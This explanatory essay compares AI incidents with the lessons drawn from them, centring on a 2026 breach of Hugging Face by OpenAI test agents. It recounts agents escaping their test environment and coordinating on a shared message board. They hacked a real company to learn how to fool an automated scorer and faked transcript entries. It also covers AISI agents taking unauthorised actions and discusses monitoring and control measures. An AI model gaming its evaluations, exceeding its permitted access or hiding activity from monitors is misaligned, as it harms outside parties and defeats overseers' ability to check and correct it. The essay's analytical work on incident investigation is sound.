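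Romano later recommended that laws passed after a crisis expire unless renewed, so that legislators could keep what works. Australia has more time than Congress had after WorldCom, since its bill will come at least three months after the public learned of the breach. Parliament could use those months to examine what went wrong, but it would need to see the review's findings.

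## Do the lessons drawn match the causes that investigators find?

Australia has kept its review of the Medicare breach secret, so outsiders can't check whether the promised laws address what went wrong. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is easier to judge, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report on it on 26 August. That was five weeks after OpenAI admitted its agents were responsible, and many people had already drawn their lessons by then.

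A lesson can miss the cause of an incident in three ways:

- **Wrong facts:** people are mistaken about who did what, or why. The US Air Force's simulated drone never killed its operator, because there was no simulation.
- **Wrong level:** people blame the last step and overlook the root cause. The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash was looking at her phone, but Uber had rarely checked what its drivers were doing.
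- **Wrong remedy:** the new rule would not have prevented the event or limited the harm. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves as AI would not have protected Scott Shambaugh from MJ Rathbun, which already did.

Someone who knows exactly what happened can still propose a useless rule, and someone who has the story wrong can propose a good one.

### What the first reports got wrong

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit known software flaws. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

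Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributed the breach to a single model, and Scientific American reported that a single agent "went rogue". Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* put the number of models at two. In late August, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had taken part "instead of one or two".

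NPR had not been wrong, because many agents can run on one model at the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The July reports missed how many agents there were and that they had worked together. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

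The early reports also got the motive wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated the usual explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Based on the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

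OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have had full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if some agents were looking for solutions and others, probably most, were looking for the scorer.

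The old explanation persisted despite the new evidence. A day after the reports came out, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, still wrote that the agents had attacked to obtain the answers. The reports also led to new mistakes. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. The passage he cited instead describes agents that believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early. Other agents urged them to run experiments that might wreck their own tasks but would send back information about the scorer.

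Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* stated that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The article was reporting on an opinion piece by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who had correctly written that the agents were worried about the scorer. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent explain why it would alter its records, the purpose was to fool the scorer, not a person. This is only partly reassuring because people read the same records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, although all the faked entries the investigators found were small tests.

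Experts who commented early also had to guess. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, answered that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Later evidence favours Hobbhahn, because each agent had been instructed to use only one specified flaw.

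This doesn't mean that the early reporting was careless. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a changing account is a failure only if the changes are unannounced, and that a dated correction preserves what people knew at the time. But people who have drawn a lesson from the first version may never see the correction.

### Demands, changes and causes

OpenAI described several causes, including that its agents hardly ever gave up. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, though nobody meant to include impossible tasks.

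Another cause was that OpenAI's system for reading models' reasoning and flagging misconduct was not running on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it may be worse at detecting the next incident than this one.

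Staff had also seen warning signs. In late May one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The repairs happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that it existed, and the tests soon restarted. "Monitoring was off" is therefore true but incomplete, because staff had observed the behaviour about six weeks before the attack and the people who needed that information did not get it.

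Outsiders made their demands before most of this was public. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for a congressional investigation and independent oversight. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, led a letter with 23 questions in August and complained in September that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry.

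The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) made the most memorable demand, but a switch by itself would have been the wrong remedy. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, and did so on 19 July once it had noticed them, but in the preceding week it didn't know that it needed to. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) relays their suspicion that OpenAI ended the tests without realising what the agents were doing. If so, OpenAI halted most of the attack by accident, eight days before it knew that the attack was its own.

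| Cause | OpenAI's change | Public demand that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents persisted with tasks they could not solve | Training that rewards agents for stopping or reporting a broken task | Casar asked for the task prompt and scoring incentives |
| Nothing monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | Compulsory monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or tests | Lieu's kill switch, if something triggers it in time |
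| Early warnings did not reach the right people | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run | Blumenthal wanted compulsory independent audits |
| The test environment did not hold | Stronger isolation and less internet access | Casar asked for guardrails that would prevent a repeat |

OpenAI's changes fit the causes it described, and some are specific enough to check. For example, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

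Kahn doubts that OpenAI's plan to monitor models by having other AI models read their reasoning will work. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, found that the AI he used to analyse the incident was often wrong or hard to understand. Kahn would rather companies treated agents like employees who might turn against them, with strict limits on access and live monitoring of the network.

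Greenblatt's experience is weaker evidence against monitoring than it looks, because he needed AI to reconstruct how hundreds of agents had worked together over several days, while a monitor only has to detect one agent doing something it shouldn't. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which a monitor should be able to catch. But monitoring depends on models that reason in readable language. Blumenthal pointed out that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model on 3 September, a week after its report.

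### How independent was the investigation?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first hosted them at its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the team reviewed was from 7 July or later. Blumenthal's complaint that OpenAI had allowed data from only one week was therefore wrong about the formal terms but nearly right in practice. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

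The terms excluded the agents' activity in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also excluded any assessment of how training had produced the behaviour, how good the safeguards were, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The team had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access too.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

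Critics thought this fell far short of independence. Casar objected to "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Kahn, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. When Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded internal communications, OpenAI pointed to its "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to CyberScoop.

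The best evidence for the critics comes from the investigators, who write in a footnote that they were conscious their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a crash investigator with legal powers would not have this concern, because they would not need the airline's invitation.

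The free access caused a different problem. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. It also invented differences between two sets of data. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule it out. Having a rival company's model also analyze the transcripts would have been a useful check.

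Some criticism went too far. Kahn asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, but they attribute much of the gap to resets that wiped parts of the record as the agents worked. They saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts. Their report also embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests it was not a whitewash.

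OpenAI had more control over what the independent report examined than over what it concluded. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week and what they wrote about their reasons. It provides no evidence of why OpenAI's staff failed to act on the warnings, because that was outside its terms, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of that failure. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Still, the independent report covers how the agents behaved, while most proposed rules are about how companies behave.

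### Proposals for proper investigations

METR had described a more ambitious proposal, summarised by The Decoder, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. AI companies would log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. They would examine what the agent did and how it reasoned, then which parts of its training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address that cause.

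METR had proposed that investigators trace an incident's root cause by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators got most of the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data, so they could not trace the root cause this way. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

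METR's plan can work only if companies agree to it. Arnold and Llerena wanted a federal agency modelled on the NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash in Tempe. The new agency could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and the law would shield some confidential information.

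The claim that nobody examined the breach without OpenAI's consent is correct for OpenAI's side of it, but Hugging Face investigated its own systems and published what it found. Fortune (2026) published a broader claim, that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so the public would have heard about that incident even if OpenAI had said nothing, but might never have learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

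Speed is the main argument for voluntary access. Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after agreeing the terms, while the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash. If an investigation of an AI agent took that long, the company might have retired the model before it ended. But the NTSB also released early findings, and a new agency could do the same while keeping its power to demand the remaining records. It would need staff who understand the technology, as well as enough computing power to analyse the records. Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 worth of computing for six days' work.

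### How the AI Security Institute reported its own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that July, when an agent in one of its tests tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened, why, and what the institute will change, so the public learned of the incident and its causes at the same time.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Outsiders can't calculate such a rate for OpenAI's tests, because the published reports say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's rates apply only to this challenge, and one persistent agent took most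 of the 19 actions.

AISI blamed itself for several things. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents what they must not do online. Nobody was watching the runs live, so the security team found out from unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI did not consider this a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

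Publishing the causes at once did not stop Scientific American from using the familiar word "rogue" in its headline, *AI agents went rogue again*. An engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK objected that the word did not fit what AISI had found. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. AISI sells no models, so it had less reason than the developers to stage one.

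AISI's changes follow from its findings. It is restricting internet access in its hacking tests, adding live monitoring, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. But AISI, like OpenAI, investigated itself. It asked METR for an independent review, but they had not yet agreed on its scope. AISI's report is more convincing than OpenAI's mainly because it is more specific about the institute's own bad decisions.

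### Ten cases compared

The ten cases below are well known, and in each one somebody later published evidence about the cause. Three predate AI agents, one involved a robotaxi, and six involved agents.

| Case | First public story | Main lesson or rule | Cause later found | Who investigated | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A chatbot turned racist within a day | Anticipate malicious users before release | Users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked | Microsoft | Yes, on Microsoft's word |
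| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | Facebook shut down an AI that had invented a language | None | Training rewarded good deals, not good English | Facebook's researchers, before the alarm | Wrong facts |
| Uber, 2018 | A distracted driver and a car that did not brake | Uber added a second employee and monitored its staff | The driver's distraction, Uber's poor safety culture and weak state oversight | NTSB | Wrong level at first; Uber's changes fit, but Arizona left a gap |
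| Cruise, 2023 | The robotaxi braked hard after another driver hit a woman | California suspended Cruise's permits | The car misread the crash and dragged her, and Cruise did not say so | Regulators and a law firm hired by Cruise | Wrong facts at first, then yes |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent panicked and deleted a database | Separate test and live databases | Nothing enforced the freeze or kept the agent from live data | Replit | Wrong level in the story; the fix fits |
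| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent wiped a company's data in nine seconds | Railway delays deletions by 48 hours | An overpowered token and immediate deletion | Railway | Partly, since similar tokens remain |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | An agent attacked a volunteer on its own initiative | Make operators traceable and liable (proposed) | Unsettled, but the operator was at least negligent | Shambaugh | Yes, whichever account is true |
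| Hugging Face, 2026 | One or two agents broke in to steal answers | Kill switch (proposed); monitoring of tests | Unsolvable tasks, missing monitoring and neglected warnings | OpenAI; METR and Redwood on the agents' behaviour | Wrong facts; OpenAI's changes mostly fit |
| AISI, 2026 | Agents went rogue and deceived people | Restrict internet access and monitor tests live | Open internet access, no live monitoring and some faulty prompts | AISI | Yes, on AISI's word |
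| Medicare, 2026 | An OpenAI agent hacked a health portal | Compulsory incident reporting (promised) | An agent that kept trying, an old portal and slow detection | OpenAI and an unpublished government review | Partly, since reporting would not have stopped the breach |

These cases can't show how often the lessons drawn from incidents fail to match the causes. An incident may become famous because the first story was dramatic, and dramatic stories may be wrong more often than dull ones. Most incidents never get a published cause. Richards and colleagues looked at 962 incidents and found five official responses that met the database's definition. The last column is also a judgement, and another reader could reasonably call OpenAI's changes a partial match because nobody has tested them.

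In several rows, the fix matched the cause better than the first explanation did, probably because the people who made the fix could see the records. Replit's engineers, for example, could look at how their own product connected the agent to live data, so they did not have to rely on the agent's claim that it had panicked.

The lessons may also match the causes because the same organisation supplied both. Microsoft, Replit, Railway, OpenAI and AISI each explained the cause and chose the remedy. An organisation that does both can make them match without lying, by looking hardest at the causes it already knows how to fix. Railway, for example, added the missing delay within days but postponed changes to its tokens.

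In the Uber case, by contrast, the NTSB had no product to defend, and it faulted Arizona as well as the driver and the company. If Uber had been the only investigator, the public might have heard little about the state's part. More independent investigations might therefore make the last column look worse, because they would find causes nobody had yet addressed.

### When is a rule sound although the story behind it was wrong?

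Blumenthal was wrong about the decoys, but his case for compulsory audits does not depend on them. It rests on the fact that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Arnold and Llerena's case for an agency does not depend on the decoys either, because no public body had both the job and the expertise to find out whether the agents were hiding from people or from a scorer.

One way to test a rule is to check whether it would still have helped under the corrected account of the incident. Monitoring passes because it could have raised the alarm whether one agent was involved or 700, and whether the agents were looking for answers or for a scorer. Keeping test answers off the internet would have been a sensible response to the first account, that the agents were stealing answers, but it would not have helped because they could already produce the flags themselves.

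The corrected facts can also change what a sound rule should contain. If a single agent had broken out, OpenAI could have concentrated on securing its test environment. Because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, it also had to stop them from passing messages and teach them to distrust one another's instructions. One agent, for example, had hesitated to attack a real company until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

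The agents' motive also matters. OpenAI might have prevented the attack by telling its agents that no scorer would check how they had found the flag. But the agents would then probably have submitted the flags they had worked out, and OpenAI would have recorded excellent results from models that had cheated. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible is a better remedy because it addresses why they cheated.

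A rule may also be worth having for reasons unrelated to the incident. After thalidomide, Congress required proof that drugs are effective. That requirement did not address the cause of the disaster, but patients still benefit from knowing that a drug works. Supporters of such a rule should state these other reasons openly. If they rely on the incident instead, an opponent who disproves their account of it will seem to have refuted the whole case for the rule.

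A lesson is also better supported when a second incident leads to it. OpenAI and AISI ran different tests with mostly different models, and both concluded that a person or an automated system should have been watching the agents live. The case for monitoring such tests therefore no longer depends on getting every detail of the Hugging Face breach right. But both were tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so the lesson applies much less to a small company whose coding agent finds the wrong access token.
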